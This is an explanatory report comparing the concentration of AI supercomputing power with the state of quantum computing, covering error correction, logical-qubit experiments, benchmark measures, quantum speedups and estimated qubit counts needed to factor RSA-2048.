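In data from Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Joint projects held the rest. The largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity, so one more large machine could shift the shares noticeably. The direction of the change is still fairly certain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is mostly private and the true public share is probably below 15 percent.

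Newer figures from Epoch AI show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These shares come from estimates of chip purchases, so they don't depend on locating individual data centres.

Epoch AI's list of sites had grown to 99 by the end of November 2026, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A slightly earlier version listed 96 sites with 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Those figures imply a world total of about 34 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 53 million.

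The most powerful supercomputer on the TOP500, LineShine, is in China, but most of the AI capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, based on the estimate for Colossus 2 before its late-November revision. LineShine's FP16 peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s, so the Horinger site, which isn't on the TOP500, has about seven times LineShine's capacity for AI work.

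### Why the TOP500 has stopped changing

Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, down from 45 a year earlier. TOP500 (2026) calls 27 the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". The list's combined score rose by 4.4 percent in six months, or about 9 percent a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

The TOP500, quoted by ITPro, explains that growth has moved to "AI factories" and "from capability systems to capacity systems". Capability systems solve single problems that are too large for other machines, while capacity systems run many jobs at once, such as answering millions of users. ITPro adds that AI companies are buying so much memory and other hardware that supercomputer centres struggle to get parts.

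Pilz and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so their owners must have used most of that computing power for other things. But describing these sites only as "capacity" machines is incomplete, since they also run the largest single training jobs in the world.

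AI is probably not the only reason for the low turnover. TOP500 had already reported a record low in November 2020, before the rush to build AI data centres. The top ten also tends to change little between generations of large public machines, and Discovery, for example, is two years away. The list is still changing further down, where the score needed to rank 50th rose by 12 percent in six months.

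### What exascale machines still drive

Exascale supercomputers are no longer the largest concentrations of computing power, and they no longer set the pace of its growth, as they did until about 2023. They matter today because of the kind of computing they do and who can use it.

Exascale supercomputers are built for high-precision science. When El Capitan took first place in 2024, Addison Snell, head of the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, said in insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) that science still depends mainly on modelling and simulation, which need high precision. Recent cuts to FP64 (64-bit arithmetic) on AI chips make them less suited to this work. An AI company with H100s could run a climate model very fast, but it has no commercial reason to, and its next data centre may be much worse at it. Laboratories that buy supercomputers for simulation give chipmakers a reason to keep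 FP64 circuits, as AMD has done in Lux's chips.

Exascale machines also keep some computing power under public control. Researchers can rent AI chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than a university can afford. A government can give time on a public machine to work that has no paying customer.

Lux is only partly public. Oak Ridge runs it for the Department of Energy, but AMD shares the cost. Half of the machine's time goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, and the other half goes to paying users and AMD. The Genesis Mission's half amounts to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.3 percent of Colossus 2.

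Europe plans larger systems, according to the think tank interface: 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, for researchers and small companies, and five proposed "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, for the most advanced models. If every factory reached its maximum and every gigafactory its minimum, the 24 sites together would have 975,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what Colossus 2 has now.

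## What a quantum computer computes with, and how its power is measured

A quantum computer works by changing numbers called amplitudes. Every possible result of reading the qubits has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that result. One qubit has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. If both are 0.707, each result has a probability of 0.5. Quantum algorithms depend on amplitudes cancelling each other, which is possible because an amplitude, unlike a probability, can be negative or, more generally, a complex number.

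### A two-qubit example

Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their squares add up to 1. Each gate, often a microwave or laser pulse, changes the amplitudes by a fixed rule. The example uses two gates:

- The Hadamard gate acts on one qubit. It takes each pair of results that differ only in that qubit and replaces their amplitudes a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.
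- The controlled-Z (CZ) gate acts on two qubits. It flips the sign of the amplitude for 11 and leaves the others alone.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard on both qubits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CZ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hadamard on the second qubit | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Probability of each result | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

After the first two gates, the qubits are in superposition, with all four results possible. The CZ gate changes a sign but none of the squares, so reading the qubits right after it would show no difference. The last gate makes the sign change affect the results by turning the amplitude for 10 into (0.5 − 0.5)/√2, which is 0, and the amplitude for 11 into (0.5 + 0.5)/√2, which is 0.707. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference. Without the CZ gate, the possible results would have been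 00 and 10.

At the end, the measured values of the two qubits always match, although each is random by itself. If the qubits were independent, every amplitude would be a number for the first qubit times a number for the second, so the amplitudes for 00 and 11 would have the same product as those for 01 and 10. Two qubits are entangled when these products differ, and here they are 0.5 and 0.

Reading the qubits, called measurement, returns either 00 or 11 and destroys the superposition, so the user can't see the amplitudes. To estimate the probabilities, the user has to run the circuit (the whole sequence of gates) many times and count how often each result appears.

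### Why it does not try all answers at once

A Hadamard gate on each of 50 qubits gives all 2^50 results equal amplitudes, and for some problems further gates can mark the right answer by flipping the sign of its amplitude. But a measurement at that point returns one result at random, with about a one in 10^15 chance of being right, which is no better than guessing. The algorithm needs more gates that make the wrong answers' amplitudes cancel. Popular accounts often omit this step and say that a quantum computer tries all answers at once. Researchers know how to make the amplitudes cancel for only some problems, and the best-known cases are Shor's algorithm for factoring and Grover's for searching.

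Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) repeats the related claim that 300 qubits can store more information than there are particles in the known universe. Describing the state of 300 qubits can take 2^300 amplitudes, or about 2 × 10^90, but reading the qubits yields at most 300 bits.

The number of amplitudes does explain why ordinary computers struggle to imitate quantum ones. Fifty-six qubits have 7.2 × 10^16 amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, they would fill 1.15 million terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of LineShine. Quantinuum (2024), which builds quantum computers from charged atoms, stopped selling an exact simulator for its H2-1 machine when it upgraded the machine to 56 qubits. But a machine that is hard to imitate isn't necessarily useful, because the hardest circuits to imitate are random ones that solve no practical problem.

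### Noise

An ordinary logic gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards 0 or 1. A quantum gate can't do this, because every value in between is a valid amplitude. The National Academies' *Essential Hardware Components of a Quantum Computer* explains that small errors in the control pulses therefore accumulate as the program runs. Pulses can also disturb neighbouring qubits, and a qubit can leave its two working states, which engineers call leakage.

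Two-qubit gates are usually the largest source of error. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of error, a circuit of 1,000 such gates runs without error about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000). Quantinuum estimates that its H2-1 quantum computer came close to this figure on a hard test, running random circuits on all 56 qubits without error about 35 percent of the time.

At the same error rate, a circuit of 7,500 gates would run without error only once in about 1,800 attempts. Yet IBM (2026) advertises accurate computations with more than 7,500 operations on Nighthawk r2, its 120-qubit processor. This is possible with error mitigation, in which users run a circuit many times and correct the average statistically. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, estimate that this takes about 1/α² times as many runs, where α is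 roughly the share of the signal that survives the noise. If 1 percent survives, the user needs 10,000 times as many runs. Nighthawk r2 can do up to 100,000 runs a second, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of gates.

### Error correction with the surface code

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing copies of it and taking a majority vote. *Advancements in superconducting quantum computing* explains that this doesn't work for qubits, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and reading it destroys the superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one logical qubit over many entangled physical qubits and reads only extra qubits that carry information about errors.

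The surface code is the most studied way to do this. It works in cycles:

1. A square grid of d × d data qubits holds the logical state. The number d is the code distance.
2. Another d² − 1 measurement qubits sit among them. Each one interacts with two or four neighbouring data qubits.
3. The control system reads the measurement qubits. Each reading shows whether a property that the neighbours share, such as whether an even number of them are 1, has changed since the last cycle. It doesn't reveal any single data qubit's value. About half of the checks look for flips between 0 and 1, and the rest look for flipped signs.
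4. An ordinary computer runs a program called a decoder, which works out the most likely errors from the pattern of changed readings.

A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors in a cycle, so a distance-7 code can correct any three. It can detect up to d − 1 errors if the user discards the runs in which they occur, according to *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays*.

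A larger grid also has more places for errors to happen. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Surface Code* notes that the expected number of errors grows as d² while the number the code is sure to correct grows only as d. Larger grids still help if errors are rare enough, because the code usually fails only when errors line up across the grid, and most sets of errors don't. The physical error rate below which a larger grid is better is the threshold. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.1 percent for the surface code, depending on the kind of noise and the decoder. Below the threshold, the logical error rate per cycle is approximately

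ε = C × (p / p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_thr is the threshold and C is a constant. Each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by p_thr/p. Researchers call this ratio the suppression factor, Λ.

### Willow and the cost of a logical qubit

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024), published in *Nature* that December, gave the first clear demonstration of a surface code below the threshold, using Google's Willow chip. The team built a distance-7 code from 101 of the chip's 105 superconducting qubits: 49 data qubits, 48 measurement qubits and 4 that removed leakage. For comparison, it ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the chip. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step in distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, reaching 0.143 percent per 1.1-microsecond cycle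 at distance 7. The distance-7 logical qubit kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

Willow stored a logical qubit in this experiment but did no calculation with it. The team decoded the distance-7 code's data afterwards, though they decoded a distance-5 code in real time on a smaller chip. The smaller chip also had bursts of errors about once an hour, and the team did not know why. In a simpler code, these bursts kept the logical error rate from falling below about 10^-10 per cycle.

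Google's team says many applications would need an error rate below 10^-10. The formula above shows how many physical qubits that would take, at 2d² − 1 per logical qubit. Willow's results imply a C of about 0.03. The table assumes that C stays the same and that nothing like the hourly bursts interferes.

| Suppression factor Λ | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
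| 2.14 (Willow) | 51 | 5,201 |
| 4.28 (half of Willow's physical error rate) | 27 | 1,457 |
| 10 | 17 | 577 |

Halving the physical error rate cuts the number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit by more than two-thirds, so no single ratio is right for all machines. People often quote 1,000, which an earlier Google paper, *Exponential suppression of bit or phase errors with cyclic error correction*, gives for a suppression factor of about 10. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) gives 3,000 for a physical error rate of 0.1 percent. Other codes may need fewer physical qubits. *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* (Bravyi, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes codes that store several logical qubits in one block and have a threshold of 0.7 percent. These codes need links between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat chip.

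### Logical qubits since Willow

Google's *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) describes a learning program that used the error checks to keep retuning more than a thousand control settings. This program and a better decoder lowered Willow's distance-7 error rate to 0.077 percent per cycle. In the same month, a Harvard-led team reported a 448-atom machine that also corrected errors below the threshold.

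The lowest logical error rate so far comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used the colour code, a relative of the surface code that makes some logical gates easier. Each run had 20 cycles.

| Distance | Physical qubits used | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
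| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^-6 |

The suppression factor is about 12. If it stayed the same at larger distances, Helios's design would reach an error rate of 10^-10 at distance 17, with 433 physical qubits per logical qubit, about a twelfth as many as Willow would need. But the distance-7 result is based on only three failures, and Lavasani and colleagues give a 68 percent confidence interval of 3 to 9 errors per million cycles. No one has tested larger distances on this machine, because it has too few qubits.

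The team also ran two-qubit gates between logical qubits. At distance 5, the error was 7 × 10^-5 per random two-qubit operation, compared with 9.5 × 10^-4 without encoding. These operations all belong to a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful program also needs other gates, which the machine would build from specially prepared "magic states". Lavasani and colleagues list high-quality magic states and real-time decoding as the next steps.

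Some recent announcements have much higher counts of logical qubits. Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, got 94 logical qubits out of Helios's 98 physical ones. The code has distance 2, so it can detect a single error but not correct it, and the team discarded runs with detected errors. A distance-4 version with 48 logical qubits had no logical errors in thousands of runs, but the team kept only 62 percent of runs per cycle. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would survive ten cycles. In July 2026, IBM announced a computation with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 logical two-qubit operations, which also relied on detecting errors. These methods are useful for short computations, but they can't support long ones unless a much smaller share of runs is discarded.

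### Four kinds of hardware

| Type | What the qubit is | Speed of a two-qubit gate | Main source of error | Supporting equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | A tiny circuit on a chip | Tens to hundreds of nanoseconds | Gates, and differences between qubits | Refrigerator near absolute zero, microwave electronics, wiring |
| Trapped ion | A charged atom held by electric fields | Tens of microseconds to milliseconds | Gates, and moving the ions | Vacuum chamber, lasers, light detectors |
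| Neutral atom | An uncharged atom held by a laser beam | About a microsecond or less, but moving atoms takes much longer | Gates, and lost atoms | Vacuum chamber, many laser beams, cameras |
| Photonic | A particle of light | Very fast, but many gates fail and need another attempt | Lost photons | Light sources, optical chips, detectors that often need cooling |

The speeds for the first two types are 2018 figures from the National Academies, but the large gap between the two remains. Superconducting chips are fast, but no two manufactured qubits are exactly alike, and each connects only to its neighbours. IBM has cooled its linked refrigerators to less than 0.015 degrees above absolute zero, according to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026).

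Ions of the same type are identical, and Helios can bring any two of them together, but moving them takes time and adds errors. In simulations by Lavasani and colleagues, two-qubit gates account for 43 percent of Helios's error budget, and errors in waiting qubits, mostly related to transport, account for 36 percent. However, the slowness makes decoding easier. The team's fast decoders take up to half a millisecond per cycle, about a tenth of the time the machine takes. This implies that a Helios cycle lasts several milliseconds, during which Willow runs thousands of cycles.

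Neutral atoms are easy to gather in large numbers, and lasers can rearrange them during a computation. Photons hardly interact with each other, so photonic machines need many spare photons and repeated attempts to make a two-qubit gate. Photon losses are hard to compare with the gate errors of the other three types.

### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
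|---|---|---|
| Qubit count | Physical qubits in the machine | How often they go wrong |
| Two-qubit gate error | How often one such gate fails | Errors from waiting, moving and reading qubits |
| Connectivity | Which pairs can interact directly | The quality and speed of those interactions |
| Quantum volume | The largest random circuit, with as many layers as qubits, that passes a test | Speed, and performance on circuits of other shapes |
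| Layer operations per second (CLOPS) | How fast the machine runs layers of gates | Whether the answers are right |
| Logical qubits | Encoded qubits | Code distance and discarded runs |
| Logical error rate | Errors per cycle or per logical gate | How many logical qubits there are, and often whether they can compute |

Even the qubit count is ambiguous. Hardwareluxx's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3* lists 458 physical qubits for Nighthawk r2, of which users can program 120. The first Nighthawk had 218 couplers between neighbouring qubits, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack*, and the r2 version adds a reset device for each programmable qubit. Since 120 + 218 + 120 is 458, the larger figure probably includes the couplers and reset devices. A legal threshold in qubits would have to specify which count applies.

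A published gate error may describe the best pair of qubits, the average pair or a gate in isolation. For Helios, Dasu and colleagues report an error of about 0.08 percent for the gate itself and about 0.2 percent when they infer it from full circuits.

Connectivity affects the number of gates a program needs. If two qubits aren't neighbours, the machine has to bring their states together through a series of swaps, each of which usually takes three two-qubit gates. Quantum volume accounts for this effect, but checking the result requires simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer, which becomes impossible as machines grow.

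### A larger machine that does less

Proctor and colleagues propose a measure that avoids some of these problems. Their QUOPS score is the size of the largest random circuit that a machine can run while keeping about 61 percent of the signal. Each single-qubit rotation counts as one operation and each two-qubit gate as two. The circuit can't be too narrow or too shallow. To check the answer without simulating the circuit, the team runs it forwards and then in reverse, which should return the qubits to a known state.

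They tested two machines for which qubit count points the wrong way:

| | ibm_boston | Quantinuum H2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Superconducting | Trapped ion |
| Qubits | 156 | 56 |
| Direct connections | Up to three neighbours | Any pair |
| QUOPS score | 204 | 1,320 |
| Qubits used for that score | 6 | 12 |
| Useful operations per second | 310,000 | 353 |

H2-1 has about a third as many qubits but can run circuits more than six times as large. Neither machine used more than a quarter of its qubits to get its score, so more qubits of the same quality would not have raised either score.

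For small circuits, ibm_boston is nearly 900 times as fast as H2-1, but it loses that advantage on larger ones. With heavy error mitigation, ibm_boston could run a circuit of 899 operations, though its rate would fall to an estimated 91 useful operations per second, a figure that is partly extrapolated. H2-1 can run a circuit 1.5 times as large at 353 useful operations per second without mitigation. The IBM machine is the better choice for many small circuits, and H2-1 is better for one circuit of a thousand operations.

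Many of the paper's authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines score highest, but the lead author works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The software is public, so others can check the scores. Google's staff ran the test on Willow, which scored 216 at 20 million operations per second. Helios scored 1,504.

By the same measure, factoring a 2,048-bit encryption key would need a score of about 250 million, more than 100,000 times Helios's score. Physical qubits alone are unlikely to score far above 10,000, so going further requires error correction. When Proctor and colleagues ran the test on Helios with up to eight error-corrected logical qubits, the score fell from 1,504 to 40, because the extra operations added more errors than the code removed. They used a simple distance-3 code, and they estimate that 20 to 30 logical qubits made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical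 ones could comfortably score above 10,000.

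## Where a quantum computer is faster and where it is not

Quantum computers are slow at ordinary arithmetic. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that even a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits would do about 10,500 FP16 multiplications a second, while a single Nvidia A100 chip does 195 trillion. A quantum computer can therefore be faster only on problems it can solve in far fewer steps.

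A quantum speedup means that the quantum computer's running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of the best known classical method. The quantum computer may still be slower at a particular size. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, add that the comparison can change because someone may find a better classical method.

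| Speedup | Example | Growth in classical work | Growth in quantum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, or close to it | Factoring, when the key grows from 1,024 to 2,048 bits | About a billion times | About six times |
| Quadratic | Searching an unsorted list that becomes a million times as long | A million times | A thousand times |
| None known | Adding up a list that becomes a million times as long | A million times | A million times |

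Some problems fall between the first two rows, with cubic or quartic speedups, but they are rare. Kammerlander and colleagues list only a little over twenty problems with good evidence for anything better than a quadratic speedup, though they don't claim the list is complete.

### Shor's factoring algorithm

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number N into its two prime factors. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for this in 1994. With N = 15, it works like this:

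1. Pick a number g, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by N. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. The length of the repeating pattern, called the period r, is 4.
2. To find r for a large N, the quantum computer puts many exponents into superposition and calculates the remainder for each one. A measurement of the remainder would return only one of them, at random.
3. A series of gates called the quantum Fourier transform makes the amplitudes cancel, except near values that are related to the period. The computer measures one of these, and an ordinary computer works out r from it.
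4. The ordinary computer calculates g^(r/2), which is 49, and takes the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the factors.

Some choices of g fail, and the user then tries another.

The best known classical method for factoring a large number N, the general number field sieve, takes a time of roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored with it has 829 bits and took about 2,700 core-years. By the formula, a 2,048-bit key needs about 2 × 10^11 times as much work, which would take LineShine's 13.8 million cores nearly 50 million years. This estimate is rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms and cores differ in speed.

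Kammerlander and colleagues call this speedup "superpolynomial" because the time a classical computer needs grows a little more slowly than an exponential. The speedup is fully exponential for elliptic-curve encryption, which Bitcoin uses. The best known classical attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps.

### Simulating quantum systems

The electrons in a molecule follow quantum mechanics, so an exact description needs an amplitude for every possible arrangement of the electrons. With 100 places that can each be full or empty, there are up to 2^100 amplitudes. A quantum computer can represent the same system with 100 qubits and simulate its behaviour in short time steps. A measurement reveals little of this information, but that matters less here because chemists usually want only a few numbers, such as the molecule's lowest energy.

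Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising use of quantum computers. This work may not need a larger quantum computer than code-breaking does. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that 58,000 physical qubits could find the lowest energy of a simplified model of electrons on a 16-by-16 grid, with each run taking one to four minutes.

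The evidence for a speedup is weaker for lowest-energy calculations than for factoring. Classical approximations work well for many molecules, so a quantum computer helps only with those where they fail. Kammerlander and colleagues write that researchers can produce specific hard cases for factoring, but that finding them for lowest-energy calculations is still "an important next step".

### Grover's search

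Grover's algorithm finds an item that passes some test when nothing else distinguishes it, such as the one key that decrypts a message. Here it searches four items, of which the third is the right one:

| Step | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amplitudes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip the sign of the item that passes the test | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace each amplitude a with 2 × average − a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

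The average in the second row is 0.25, so the last step turns 0.5 into 0 and −0.5 into 1. One round is therefore enough for four items. With N items, each early round adds only about 2/√N to the right item's amplitude, so the search takes about 0.8 × √N rounds. Searching a million items takes about 785 rounds, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 tests on average.

### Grover's search against an exascale machine

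If one test takes 1,000 operations, an exascale machine doing 10^18 operations a second completes it in t_c = 10^-15 seconds. A quantum computer that does one logical operation at a time, each taking 10 microseconds, needs t_q = 10^-2 seconds for the same test.

If the quantum computer makes M tests, the classical machine must make about M². They take equally long when

M × t_q = M² × t_c, which gives M = t_q / t_c.

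The length of the run at that point is M × t_q, or

T = t_q² / t_c.

Here M is 10^13 and T is 10^-4 / 10^-15 = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. The classical machine is faster on any search that takes less time than that. The quantum step time is squared in T because a slower quantum computer needs a larger problem to catch up and also takes longer over each test.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, derive the same formula and extend it to stronger speedups. If the classical machine needs M^d tests, then T = t_q × (t_q / t_c)^(1/(d − 1)). For the two machines above, this gives:

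| Speedup | Quantum tests at the crossover | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 10^13 | 3,200 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 3.2 million | 8.8 hours |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 21,500 | 3.6 minutes |

Babbush and colleagues also calculate how parallel classical computing delays the point at which a quantum computer catches up. In their most favourable case for the quantum computer, it catches up with one processor core after 2.4 hours, but with 3,000 cores only after about a year. For a real optimization method with a quadratic speedup, it catches up after 320 days against one core and 880,000 years against a million-fold parallel speedup. Search is easy to split up this way because each core can test its own share of the candidates.

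Hoefler and colleagues instead calculate how complicated each test can be if the quantum computer is to overtake a classical one within 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. They assume the quantum computer can do many operations in parallel and compare it with a single classical chip. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 68 yes-or-no logic operations per test, or a fifth of one FP16 multiplication. (Their table lists a quantum rate of 235,000 logic operations a second, but the limit of 68 follows from ten times that rate, which also fits their description of the machine.) Against the exascale machine above, the limit is a hundredth of an operation.

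Faster quantum hardware could bring the crossover down from 10^11 to 10^6 seconds, but a logical operation would have to take 32 nanoseconds, about as long as a fast physical gate on a superconducting chip takes today. Alternatively, 100,000 quantum computers could each search a share of the items. A quadratic speedup is more promising for problems that ordinary computers can't split up, but Hoefler and colleagues consider the extreme case very unrealistic.

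Grover's algorithm is therefore much less of a threat to encryption than Shor's. Finding a 128-bit key with it would take about 2^64 tests, or nearly 6 billion years at 0.01 seconds per test.

### Problems with no known speedup

Nobody knows of a useful quantum speedup for most everyday computing. Kammerlander and colleagues explain that speedups depend on very specific mathematical structure, which most real-world problems lack. Therefore, starting with an important problem and looking for a quantum algorithm to solve it seldom works.

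Much of what exascale supercomputers do falls outside the classes of problems where quantum computers look promising. Hoefler and colleagues say that current quantum algorithms won't speed up simulations such as those of weather, climate and turbulent airflow in practice in the foreseeable future. A quantum computer could take over some of a supercomputer's work in chemistry and materials science, but a weather service would still need a supercomputer.

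Quantum computers are also at a disadvantage on problems with large amounts of data, because they take in data slowly. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the future quantum computer they consider could read at most a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of one classical chip. If a search has to read a database first, the reading alone would take longer than an ordinary computer would need for the whole search.

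### How many qubits an ordinary computer can imitate

The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude and update them all after each gate. At FP64, each amplitude takes 16 bytes, so n qubits need 2^n × 16 bytes.

| Qubits | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| 34 | 275 gigabytes |
| 45 | 0.56 petabytes |
| 49 | 9.0 petabytes |
| 50 | 18.0 petabytes |
| 60 | 18,400 petabytes |

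LineShine has roughly 13 petabytes of memory, enough to store the full quantum state of at most 49 qubits. A machine with a thousand times as much memory could store the state of only ten more.

The largest simulation of a quantum computer on an exascale machine has 50 qubits, up from the previous record of 48. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes the program, JUQCS-50, which ran on 4,096 of JUPITER's nodes. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), each of JUPITER's chips can hold 34 qubits in 128 gibibytes, or 8 bytes per amplitude. JUQCS-50 uses 16,384 (2^14) chips, which adds 14 qubits, so at 8 bytes per amplitude it could reach only 48. The 50-qubit simulation must therefore use about 2 bytes per amplitude. *Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich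 Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019) describes an earlier version that reached 48 qubits with the same kind of compression, which took extra processor time.

Classical computers can sometimes simulate a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits. Some simulation methods don't store every amplitude, and they work well if the circuit is short, creates little entanglement or has a lot of noise. The circuit may also use only a few of the computer's qubits. IBM's 156-qubit ibm_boston, for example, got its best score in the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues with circuits on 6 qubits, whose 64 amplitudes fit in a kilobyte.

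### Claims based on random circuits

Several companies and laboratories have claimed that their quantum computers did something no supercomputer could. Most of these claims rest on random circuit sampling, in which a team runs a random sequence of gates many times and records the results. Interference makes some results more likely than others, so a working quantum computer should return those results more often. An ordinary computer has to simulate the circuit to do the same.

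In 2019, Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days by storing the amplitudes on disk. In 2022, Pan, Chen and Zhang produced comparable samples in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs, without storing all the amplitudes. This was easier because only about 0.2 percent of Sycamore's signal survived the noise, so the simulation could be equally inaccurate. This shortcut helps much less against newer, less noisy machines such as H2-1.

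The results are also hard to check, because confirming that a machine returned the likely ones requires calculating their probabilities, which an ordinary computer supposedly can't do. Teams therefore check smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) classes these experiments as "weak unverifiable quantum advantage". The experiments used a few thousand operations, while the plan's estimate for uses such as chemistry and code-breaking is 10^9 to 10^12. A factoring answer is easier to check, since anyone can multiply the two factors.

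*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) makes a reasonable case for claims of quantum advantage, even if a classical method later turns out to be faster. If a quantum computer answers a question in an hour, and finding the classical method takes a year of research, the quantum computer was still useful. But this applies only when somebody needs the answer, and researchers did not choose random circuits for their usefulness. The random-circuit experiments are good evidence that engineers can control many qubits at once, but they don't show a speedup on a practical problem.

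### What it would take to break RSA-2048

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in 8 hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, a gate error of 0.1 percent and a surface-code cycle of 1 microsecond. Gidney (2025) kept these assumptions and lowered the estimate to 897,864 qubits, with a running time of about five days.

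Three teams lowered the number further in 2026 by assuming different hardware:

- Webster and colleagues, at the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, keep the 0.1 percent error and the 1-microsecond cycle but use denser error-correcting codes, which need connections between more distant qubits.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use neutral atoms, which can move next to each other. They assume a cycle of 1 millisecond, faster than the several milliseconds in a recent experiment.
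- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use a type of superconducting qubit that their company, Alice & Bob, is developing.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 |
| Gidney | 897,864 | 5 days | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 |
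| Cain and colleagues | About 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

The last column shows qubits multiplied by days, because a designer can often reduce one by increasing the other. Cain and colleagues also describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but those would run for far longer. By their rule of thumb for gate times, Gidney's algorithm would take about 20 years on such a machine.

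Better algorithms account for roughly half of the drop from 20 million qubits to 897,864, in multiplicative terms. The total drop is a factor of 22. Gidney's algorithm needs 1,409 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019, which is a factor of 4.4. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit, counting everything in the machine, fell from about 3,200 to 640, which is the remaining factor of 5.1. That second reduction comes from storing idle logical qubits more densely and from using fewer, smaller "factories" for magic states.

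Part of that saving came from allowing a longer run. The 2025 estimate calls for a much smaller machine than the 2019 one, but only a quarter fewer qubit-days.

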